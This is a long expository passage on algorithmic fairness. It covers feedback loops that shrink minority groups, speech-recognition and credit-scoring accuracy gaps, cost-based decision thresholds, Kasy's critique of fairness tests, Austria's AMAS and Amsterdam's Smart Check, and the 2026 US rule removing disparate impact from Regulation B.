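Group sizes can change after a model is deployed. People who get bad results from a commercial service may stop using it, and the company then retrains its model on those who remain. As a minority group shrinks, it has less weight in the average loss, and the next model may serve it even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) called this disparity amplification in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*.

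In their model, a group's size in the next round is

current users × share who stay + new users

and the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises. If that share holds steady, the group's size settles at the number of new users divided by the share who leave. Suppose a dictation app gains 900 majority users and 100 minority users a month, and each month loses 10% of its majority users and 20% of its minority users. The groups settle at 9,000 and 500, so the minority makes up 10% of newcomers but only 5.3% of users. If the company retrains on this mix and the minority's monthly loss of users rises to 25%, its numbers fall to 400, or 4.3%.

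The process can also start with equal groups. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two equal-sized groups, with 1,000 new users joining each group every round, and began with a rule that was accurate for both. Chance differences made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. In most runs, the shrinking group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds.

They also derived conditions under which equal treatment is unstable. It tends to break down when a small change in the mix of users changes the model a lot and users respond strongly to errors. The city's loss, which grows in proportion to distance, is an extreme case. With two equal groups, any cutoff between their ideals gives the same average loss, but adding one user to either group moves the best cutoff all the way to that group's ideal. If a single rule is best for both groups, changes in the mix do no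 harm.

To test the idea on people, the researchers asked 1,000 crowd workers to copy out tweets in either African American English or standard American English, using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of the two. The workers then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. Among workers copying African American English, a training method that gives more weight to badly served users raised the estimated share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. This supports the first step of the argument, that quality affects whether people stay. The researchers simulated the later steps from the workers' answers, because the study did not involve a real service that people could leave.

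Speech recognition, the opening example in the 2018 paper, still works less well for some minorities. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial systems on recordings from the Pacific Northwest. On average, they got 20% of words wrong for African American speakers and 15% for White speakers. Google's system got 26% wrong for African American speakers and 16% for White speakers, Amazon's got 9% and 7%, and IBM's got 21% for both groups.

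Bigger models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) cite an evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 that found the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. They ran five models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the extra errors associated with two features of the dialect, a shortened final consonant cluster ("tes" for "test") and a missing "is" or "are" ("She happy").

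Automated systems probably serve some dialects worse partly because those dialects make up a small share of the training data. Mojarad and Tang cite a finding that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. But equal numbers of records do not guarantee equal accuracy. They also cite a study of Irish in which a system trained on data balanced across dialects still served some better than others.

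None of this research followed users over time to see whether they left. Other work that Mojarad and Tang cite found that African American users changed the way they spoke to be understood. Their recordings then contain less of the dialect the system needs to learn, so a group's speech could become rarer in the data even if its members kept using the service.

### Thin credit files

Borrowers cannot easily leave the credit-scoring system, but being refused a loan has a similar effect because it denies them the chance to build a repayment record. Lenders call a credit record with few accounts or a short history a thin file. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examined whether American credit scores are less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, and whether averaging over a mostly White population is the reason.

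They linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property records and marketing data, and estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so they checked whether applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), another name for the C statistic used for lung function. The AUC of a widely used score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes.

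Blattner and Nelson then built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants and tried two remedies. They reweighted the training data so that both groups counted equally, which in the city's example would cancel the flat renters' advantage. They also fitted a separate model to each group, like giving mobile-home residents their own cutoff. Neither remedy meaningfully changed the gap, whether the model was simple or complex. The separate models used similar variables in similar ways, so nearly the same formula suited both groups.

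The problem lay mainly in the records. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two. A serious past default also made the next one harder to predict. Differences in what people's files contained explained about half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest came from people who had never defaulted, possibly because less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

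Noisy records can hurt good borrowers even if the errors average out to zero. A lender's best estimate of an applicant's risk combines the applicant's own record with the average for all applicants:

estimate = a × risk suggested by the record + (1 − a) × average risk

The more informative the record, the closer a is to 1. Suppose the average risk of default is 15% and the lender approves anyone below 10%. Two applicants have records that correctly suggest a risk of 5%. For the applicant with a thick file, a is 0.8 and the estimate is 7%, so the lender approves the loan. For the other, with a thin file, a is 0.4 and the estimate is 11%, so the lender refuses. The same effect helps some risky applicants, whose thin files make them look closer to average than they are.

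Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in credit scores, measured by its standard deviation, is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would come from correcting refusals that were economically inefficient. These approval figures describe a hypothetical market with better information, and the calculation does not show how lenders could obtain that information.

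Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the conclusion that better prediction methods cannot fix the problem. Using the same kind of information as conventional scores, their machine-learning model raised the average AUC from about 85% to 91%, and accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. One reason is that length of credit history explained 15% of the variation in conventional scores but only 8% in their model's rankings, so a short history counted less against people new to credit.

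The two results conflict less than they seem to. Blattner and Nelson's tests show that reweighting and splitting the data do little, but their models performed only about as well as the commercial score, so the tests do not rule out a better model. Albanesi and Vamossy knew borrowers' postcodes but not their race, which makes their results for minorities less certain. Neither study found that minority borrowers' small share of the average was the main cause of the errors.

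It is also unclear whether better data would narrow the gap in scores. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind on a debt within four years, so the score understated Black borrowers' risk on average. Yet among people who did not fall behind, Black people's scores were 71 points lower than White people's.

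Noise can contribute to both patterns. When a score pulls everyone with a thin credit file towards the overall average, a group with more defaults looks safer than it is, while its most reliable members look riskier than they are. Perfect records would not entirely close the 71-point gap, because some people at high risk of default are lucky and repay.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that thin files may result from missed payments early in adult life, which make it harder to get credit. By age 25, 69% of Black people and 31% of White people had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report. They also cite research which found that adding more account information would widen the gap between Black and White borrowers' scores. More data would therefore help borrowers whose thin files hide their reliability, but it might not narrow the gap between the group averages.

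Errors in a shared model can also favour a minority. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online lending platform. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The researchers traced these differences partly to underwriting that underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, so Black borrowers paid less interest than their risk implied and women paid more. The profit figures cover only people who received loans, so they cannot show whether the platform turned away reliable Black applicants.

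Some adults do not appear in these comparisons. In a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) estimate that 2.7% of American adults, or about 7 million people, had no credit record in 2020. Another 9.8% had a record that was too sparse or too old to score. The bureau also corrected its widely cited estimate of the share without a record in 2010 from 11% to 5.8%. It has not yet published the new estimates by race or income. A person without a record adds no term to the average loss, so reweighting the data cannot help them.

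## Decision thresholds, profit and whose costs are counted

Even a lender with complete records on every applicant has to decide how likely repayment must be before it grants a loan. Lenders normally count only their own losses from mistakes, and a cutoff that is correct for those losses can be wrong once the borrower's losses count too.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that an applicant will repay. A loan to someone who defaults is a false positive and costs c_FP. Turning away someone who would have repaid is a false negative and costs c_FN. As with rent aid, the lender compares the expected costs of its two options, and granting the loan is cheaper when

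p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

Suppose a default costs the lender 9,000 dollars and a good loan earns it 1,000. The lender's threshold for the probability of repayment is then 9,000 / 10,000, or 90%, which matches the earlier example of approving anyone with a default risk below 10%. But borrowers also lose from mistakes. Suppose a reliable applicant who is refused a loan pays 3,000 dollars more for credit elsewhere, and a borrower who defaults loses 3,000 through fees and a damaged credit record.

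| Costs counted | c_FP | c_FN | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's only | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Lender's and borrower's | 12,000 | 4,000 | 75% |

The lender refuses everyone whose estimated chance of repayment is between 75% and 90%, although lending to them would reduce the total cost of mistakes. This group includes the reliable applicant with a thin credit file, whose estimated risk of default was 11%. The formula omits the borrower's 3,000 dollars because the lender does not pay it. No accuracy check will reveal the omission, since 90% is the correct threshold for the costs the lender entered.

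Counting the borrower's costs can also raise the threshold. If the borrower pledges a house and would lose 60,000 dollars by defaulting, c_FP becomes 69,000 dollars and the threshold rises to about 95%. A lender that considers only its own losses will lend to some people who would be better off without the loan.

### Fairness tests and the employer's profit

The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks most tests of algorithmic fairness leave out the same people. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), he sets out a simple model of hiring in which an employer pays every worker the same wage, w, and wants to hire anyone whose contribution to profits, M, is greater than w. The employer cannot observe M in advance, so it predicts M from each candidate's features and hires those whose expected M exceeds w.

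Suppose a good worker brings in 100,000 dollars, a bad one brings in nothing, and the job pays 60,000. Hiring a bad worker costs the employer 60,000 and turning down a good one costs it 40,000, so it should hire anyone with at least a 60% chance of being good. This calculation leaves out the value of the job to the candidate.

Kasy then looks at how economists test such decisions for discrimination. One method, the hit rate test, comes from research on police searches of cars. If searches of White drivers turn up drugs more often than searches of Black drivers, the police could find more drugs by searching more White drivers and fewer Black ones. Under the test, this is evidence of discrimination against Black drivers. Applied to hiring, the test compares the share of good workers among the people hired from each group. If the Black hires turn out better, the employer could have made more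 money by hiring more Black candidates, and this forgone profit is the evidence of discrimination.

Computer scientists call this comparison predictive parity, which means equal false discovery rates. Kasy argues that tests for equal false positive and true positive rates follow similar logic, because all these tests accept unequal treatment if differences in M explain it. He illustrates the consequences with two invented cases.

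In one example, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that Lakisha is more likely to have children and Jamal is more likely to have to care for elderly relatives, which could make them less available outside normal hours. An economist finds no discrimination because the algorithm is maximising profits as intended. In the other example, a university predicts applicants' grades and sets different cutoffs for different groups to partly correct for the low number of minority students. A rejected White applicant complains, and an auditor concludes that the algorithm is biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

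For example, suppose 50% of White candidates and 30% of Black candidates would be good workers, because the Black candidates went to worse schools, and an employer can predict perfectly who they are. If the employer hires exactly those people, every error rate is zero in both groups, so the rule passes all of these tests while hiring White candidates at a higher rate. If the employer then hires another 20 of every 100 Black candidates to equalise the hiring rates, those 20 come from the 70 who would not be good workers. The false positive rate becomes 29% for Black candidates and stays at zero for White candidates, so the correction fails the test of equal false positive rates, which the original rule passed.

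### How far the argument goes

Kasy proves that if an employer's profit is close to what it would earn with perfect foresight, the differences between groups in these error rates must be small. One step of the proof gives a limit that is easy to calculate. The gap between two groups' false positive rates cannot exceed

e × (1/s₁ + 1/s₂)

where e is the share of all candidates whom the employer misjudges, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of all candidates who are bad workers from each group. With two equal groups, half of them good workers, s₁ and s₂ are both 0.25. If the employer misjudges 1% of candidates, the gap can be at most 8 percentage points.

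The guarantee weakens quickly as predictions get worse. When the employer misjudges one candidate in eight, the limit on the gap reaches 100 points, which rules out nothing. The guarantee is also weak for small groups. If one group makes up 10% of candidates, a 1% error rate allows a gap of 22 points. Few real systems predict people's futures this well, so an organisation that seeks profit as best it can may still fail the tests by a wide margin.

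Kasy gives an example in which the most profitable available rule fails the hit rate test. Suppose half of each group passes an aptitude test. Everyone who passes in one group is a good worker, but only three-quarters of those who pass in the other are. If hiring someone is profitable whenever they have more than a 50% chance of being a good worker, the employer should hire everyone who passes, yet the share of good workers among its hires differs between the groups by 25 percentage points. Tests like the hit rate test therefore measure how far an employer is from the profit it could earn with perfect information, which is not quite the same as how far it is from the best profit it could actually earn.

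The argument also depends on what M stands for. In a medical programme, M can be a patient's need for care, and treating equally needy patients equally benefits both the patients and the clinic. Kasy's criticism is strongest in hiring and lending, where the organisation can gain from a decision that hurts the person it scores.

Defenders of these tests can reply that the tests still detect prejudice and error. A manager who turns away good Black candidates out of dislike loses money and fails the hit rate test. A hospital that predicts spending when it wants to find sick patients will fail a test that uses a proper measure of sickness. Kasy partly agrees, accepting that bias in this narrow sense can be one cause of unequal welfare and therefore something for policy to correct. He lists mismeasured outcomes, selective records and small samples among the reasons firms miss their own targets.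 He adds that if firms do maximise profits and predict well, algorithmic bias is probably not a central cause of racial inequality. The weak performance of Rotterdam's fraud model suggests that this condition often fails, and that the tests are worth keeping for the errors they can find.

Kasy wants researchers to ask how a system changes the distribution of welfare among the people it scores, with more weight on gains to those who are worse off. He also allows for a mixed objective that gives some weight to the organisation's profit. Someone would have to choose these weights and estimate how a job or a loan affects the welfare of the person who gets it. A strict threshold makes that effect hard to estimate because it yields no outcome data for people below the cutoff, a problem known as selective labels.

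### Austria's job-seeker profiling system

A public agency has a budget, though no profits to maximise. In 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began piloting AMAS, a system that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's three groups.

- Group A had a better than 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within seven months. The service planned to give them less support because it expected them to manage without it.
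- Group C had a less than 25% chance of 180 days' work within two years. The service planned to pass them to outside providers.
- Group B was everyone else, and would receive most of the service's own support.

The purpose was to spend money on the people who would benefit most and to save caseworkers' time. But the model predicted who would find work, which, as with the care-management programmes, does not identify who would benefit most from support.

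The published version of the main model lowered the score for women and for people from outside the European Union. AMAS also factored in caring responsibilities, but only for women. Critics objected that the system reflected past discrimination in the labour market. A lower score brought more support if it moved a person from group A to group B, but took away the service's own support if it moved them from B to C.

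Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the young adults' version from its published coefficients and applied it to people under 25 who had registered as job seekers in Vienna in 2014, before the system existed. They had records for 678 people and held back 30% for testing. This version had no group C, so the model only had to separate people who would find work, and who would get less support, from people who would not find work.

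The model classified 67% of the test group correctly. Putting everyone in group B, the supported group, would have been right about as often, because about 66% of the young people did not find 90 days' work. Half of the people the model placed in group A did not find work and would have gone without support they needed. The service's own documentation had put that figure at 27%. The model would also have saved little money, since it placed 85% of those who did find work in group B.

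Unnecessary support costs the employment service money, while a missed need harms the job seeker. By the threshold formula, a cutoff of 66% is right if wrongly withholding support is about twice as bad as wrongly giving it (0.66 / 0.34 ≈ 1.9). Achterhold and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff favoured the job seeker. But the formula assumes accurate probabilities, and if the scores had been accurate, no more than 34% of group A would have failed to find work.

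The gender bias was also in an unexpected direction, as being a woman slightly raised the score in the version for young adults, although caring responsibilities lowered it by about five times as much. Women in the test group were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work, but 19 points more likely to be placed in group A. Among those who did not find work, women were also 19 points more likely to be in group A and so go without support. These differences come from a small test group of about 200 people, and the reported error rates imply that the model put only about 20 of them in group A.

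The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates for men and women. This nearly removed the gap and reduced accuracy only from 67% to 64%. But the share of group A who found work fell from 50% to 38%, so a larger proportion of the people denied support would have needed it.

Achterhold and colleagues also point out that the training records reflect the help the service gave in the past. The score therefore estimates a person's chances if caseworkers keep giving support as before, not how that person would do without it.

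Austria's data protection authority prohibited AMAS in 2020, saying the employment service had no legal basis for this kind of profiling. The service won its first appeal, and the authority then appealed.

### Who sees a job advert

Online platforms make a similar calculation each time they choose an advert to show. Suppose an employer offers $1 per click on a job advert, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The platform then expects to earn 2 cents from showing the advert to a man and 1 cent from showing it to a woman. If a rival advert would earn 1.5 cents from either, the platform will show the job advert only to men, even though the employer asked to reach both sexes.

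Prices can have the same effect when men and women are equally interested. Suppose the platform can earn 2 cents by showing the job advert to anyone, but shops will pay 3 cents to reach a woman and 1.5 cents to reach a man. The job advert again reaches only men. The platform's objective includes the money it can earn from each showing, but not what a woman loses by not hearing about the job.

For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook, gave them identical target audiences and recorded who saw them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Both the advert's content and its budget contributed to the differences.

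In 2019 settlements with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from selecting audiences by age, sex or postcode. The settlements did not address the platform's own predictions, which had produced the skew in Ali's experiment even when advertisers made no such selection. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advert with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. Meta later extended the system to job and credit adverts. It adds a constraint to the platform's objective, but the platform still predicts clicks.

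### Disparate impact as a test of the objective

US law allows challenges to rules that harm a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court established this principle, known as disparate impact, in the 1971 employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. From 1977 it also applied to lending through Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the regulation's official commentary, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reproduces, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by means less disparate in their impact.

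Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Kasy notes that American lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of discrimination. The lender would then have to identify the business need for the model, such as avoiding defaults. Suppose an analyst finds another model with equally low losses that approves 59% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. The lender can no longer say that its business need explains the larger disparity.

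This test applies to the objective itself, because a lender has to justify what it predicts as well as how accurately. The hospital case belongs to a different area of law, but predicting avoidable costs there would have produced less disparity and suited the hospital's finances better.

The business-need defence also limits the test. An alternative must serve the lender's purpose as well as the original did, so the lender does not have to accept lower profits. In the example at the start of this section, lowering the cutoff from 90% to 75% would help borrowers but cost the lender money, and under the commentary's wording the lender could refuse. Disparate impact law therefore removes only the inequality that profit does not require. Kasy counts the comparison of approval rates alone as one of the few fairness measures that do not depend on profit, but the legal defence reintroduces that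 dependence.

### The 2026 change to US credit rules

On 22 April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from credit regulation. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in deciding whether a lender has discriminated. A neutral criterion is still illegal if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, intending to help or harm a group. A lender who picks postcodes to exclude Black applicants is therefore still breaking the law, but the new wording does not cover a model that gives weight to postcodes because they predict default, even if the effect on applicants is the same.

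The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* sets out the bureau's reasons. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the bureau reads as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its policies. It objects that earlier regulators relied on what congressional committees had written about the bill instead of the text Congress passed. It also fears that lenders will balance their decisions by race to avoid liability, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

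The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, answers that *Griggs* approved disparate impact claims under similar wording in employment law, and that Congress had that case in mind when it wrote the credit statute. Congress has amended the Act several times since 1977 without removing the test. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and when that reading fits their purpose. The dispute is largely about whether "on the basis of" refers to consequences. In American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, Elena Grigera Babinecz, a former fair-lending official at the bureau, says she thinks the bureau has a strong argument because the current Supreme Court keeps closely to a statute's wording. But courts no longer have to defer to an agency's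 reading of a law, so the bureau's view will not settle the matter.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) welcomes the change partly because lenders can use advanced models with more confidence. Consumer groups reply that regulators will find it harder to detect unintentional discrimination, the kind a model is most likely to produce. The consumer groups have the stronger argument. A model trained to predict default has no intentions to investigate, and its developers may not know which combination of inputs disadvantages a group until someone compares outcomes across groups.

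The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, acknowledged that most were opposed. It adopted the proposal largely unchanged.

The rule also affects cases like those above by narrowing what counts as discouraging people from applying for credit. The old regulation covered acts and practices, including the choice of where to advertise. The new one covers only words and images, and its commentary adds that encouraging one group does not count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. NCLC expects more lenders to show their best offers online to selected groups as a result.

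The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up to reach groups that have struggled to get loans. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, because in the bureau's view such a programme "inherently discriminates against ineligible individuals". The auditor in Kasy's admissions case used much the same reasoning. Federal credit regulation now permits these lenders to have an unintended racial gap that results from predicting default, but forbids them from running a programme that uses race to narrow it.

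### What lenders still have to check

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on homes, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business lending. Several states, including New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts, California and Illinois, have their own laws that let officials pursue lenders over discriminatory effects. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives the example of Massachusetts, whose attorney general in July 2025 announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have caused disparate harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

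Borrowers can also still sue under the federal Act and ask a court to reject the bureau's interpretation. The five-year time limit gives lenders another reason to keep testing their models, since a future administration could examine loans they are making now. However, federal agencies other than the CFPB have also retreated from enforcement. The regulator of national banks removed disparate impact from its guidance in July 2025, and Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026.

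Two lawsuits challenge the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the community group Rise Economy and two firms that help lenders comply with fair-lending law filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026, according to Public Citizen, which represents them. They argue that the bureau exceeded its authority, did not properly weigh costs and benefits, and gave the public too little time to comment. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations, whose lawyers include NCLC, brought the second suit in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced it on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Neither court appears to have ruled yet.

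## Fairness constraints and what they do to the people they are meant to protect

Regulators and auditors test finished systems, but a developer can address fairness during training by adding a constraint that limits the gap between groups in a chosen statistic. The constraint usually shrinks the gap, at least on the training data, but in some documented and simulated cases it leaves the group it is meant to protect worse off.

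### Adding a constraint to the objective

The constrained problem is to choose the model h that minimises

(1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), subject to |q_A(h) − q_B(h)| ≤ ε

Here q_A(h) and q_B(h) are the values of the chosen statistic in groups A and B, such as their false positive rates, and ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. If ε is large, the constraint has no effect. As ε shrinks, fewer models qualify, so the lowest available loss stays the same or rises.

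The invented city applies a single cutoff, c, to flat renters and mobile-home residents. For cutoffs between 40 and 50, the error rate is (50 − c)% for flat renters and (c − 40)% for mobile-home residents, and the average error falls as c rises. If the two rates may differ by at most ε points, the cutoff can be no higher than 45 + ε/2. The city therefore chooses that maximum, which gives an average error of (5 − 0.4ε)%. The cutoff stays at 50 when ε = 10 and falls to 45 when ε = 0. When ε = 4, the cutoff is 47, and the error rate is 3% for flat renters, 7% for mobile-home residents and 3.4% on average. Each one-point reduction in the permitted gap raises the average error by 0.4 points, a rate that economists call the constraint's shadow price.

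A softer version adds the gap to the objective as a penalty. The developer minimises (1 − λ) × loss + λ × gap, where the fairness weight λ runs from 0 to 1.

A developer can pursue the same end by reweighting, which multiplies each record's term in the sum by a weight so that errors on some records add more to the total than errors on others. If the city's loss is the squared distance from each group's ideal cutoff, the best single cutoff is 49. Giving every mobile-home record a weight of nine moves it to 45, the same cutoff that the constraint with ε = 0 would give. Weights do not guarantee a gap of any particular size, so the developer has to retrain the model and check the gap.

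### Amsterdam's first model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, staff decide whether to pass the application to an investigator, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city built a model called Smart Check to do this first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city released its code and documents on request and ran journalists' tests on its records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the results to trace Smart Check from training to cancellation.

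None of the model's 15 inputs recorded sex or ethnic background. They covered housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked the flag, a second investigated if necessary, and a third decided on the claim.

As in Rotterdam, the training records came from past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", but in practice staff flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the labelling left room for subjective judgement.

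The city then chose to equalise the false positive share, the people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

In a first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Staff had made a different pattern of mistakes. They had wrongly investigated women more often than men and, if anything, non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

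Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share (of the whole group) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (of those not worth investigating) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (of those flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row but the last, where it looks biased against Dutch ones. This happens because the groups have different base rates, which we can calculate from the table. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group not worth investigating. The share not worth investigating is therefore 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants, so about 60% and 47% were labelled worth investigating. These rates come from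 the city's test records and depend on its staff's judgement, and they do not show how often each group's applications are faulty in general.

### Which measures can be equal at once

Let p be a group's base rate, f its false positive rate, d its false discovery rate and m its miss rate, another name for the false negative rate. Wrong flags make up (1 − p) × f of the group and correct flags make up p × (1 − m). The ratio of wrong to correct flags is also d / (1 − d). Setting these equal and rearranging gives

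f = p / (1 − p) × d / (1 − d) × (1 − m)

Chouldechova (2017) published this equation in slightly different notation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose that in both Amsterdam groups a third of flags are wrong and the model misses 40% of the cases it should catch. The false positive rate is then 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 45% for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% for Dutch ones, regardless of how the city trained its model. When base rates differ and the model makes some correct flags and some wrong ones, any two of f, d and m can be equal across groups, but not all three.

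Chouldechova used the equation to explain the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica audited. In records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. At the usual cutoffs, defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, as the score's maker pointed out. The error rates therefore had to differ, as ProPublica had found. The difference matters to defendants if a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. If the label adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, the average sentence among people who would not have reoffended differs between the groups by the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates.

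In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about risk scores rather than the decisions based on them. The first of their three conditions is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the label. The second is that people with the label have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the label do too. All three conditions can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

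The reason takes a few lines of algebra. A calibrated score averages p over the whole group. If people with the label average a and people without it average b, then

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a and b are the same in both groups, only one value of p satisfies this equation, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a = 1 and b = 0. The theorem applies to human judges as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

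The theorems rule out closing every gap completely, but a developer may still be able to narrow all of them. Lighthouse Reports draws the stronger conclusion that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition", which does not follow from the theorems. Suppose better information allowed Amsterdam to halve both the false positive rate and the miss rate in each group. The gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 points to 9, in miss rates from 15 to 7, in the share flagged from 18 to 16, and in false discovery rates from 6 to 1.

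In Amsterdam, closing the gap on one measure would have widened it on another. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants. If the city had cut wrongful flags of non-Dutch applicants until their false positive rate matched the Dutch rate of 26%, and changed nothing else, their false discovery rate would have fallen from 33% to 23%, while the Dutch rate stayed at 40%. The gap in false discovery rates would have grown from 6 points to 17.

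### The reweighted model and the 2023 pilot

The city corrected the model for one characteristic, whether an applicant's nationality was Western or non-Western. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to the records of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for the other applicants.

Suppose the file has 100 non-Western records, 60 with the label, and 100 Western records, 40 with the label. Giving a weight of 5/6 to the 60 non-Western records with the label and the 60 Western records without it, and 5/4 to the rest, makes each of the four groups count as 50 records. In the weighted file, nationality no longer predicts the label, so inputs that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model.

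This worked on the test records, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting widened that difference too.

Equal false positive shares also do not protect honest applicants equally. If 13.7% of each group in the earlier table were wrongly flagged, the false positive rate would still be 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, because a larger proportion of the non-Dutch applicants in those records were worth investigating. The two measures would be nearly equal in a population where few people in either group are worth investigating, which is closer to the population the city serves.

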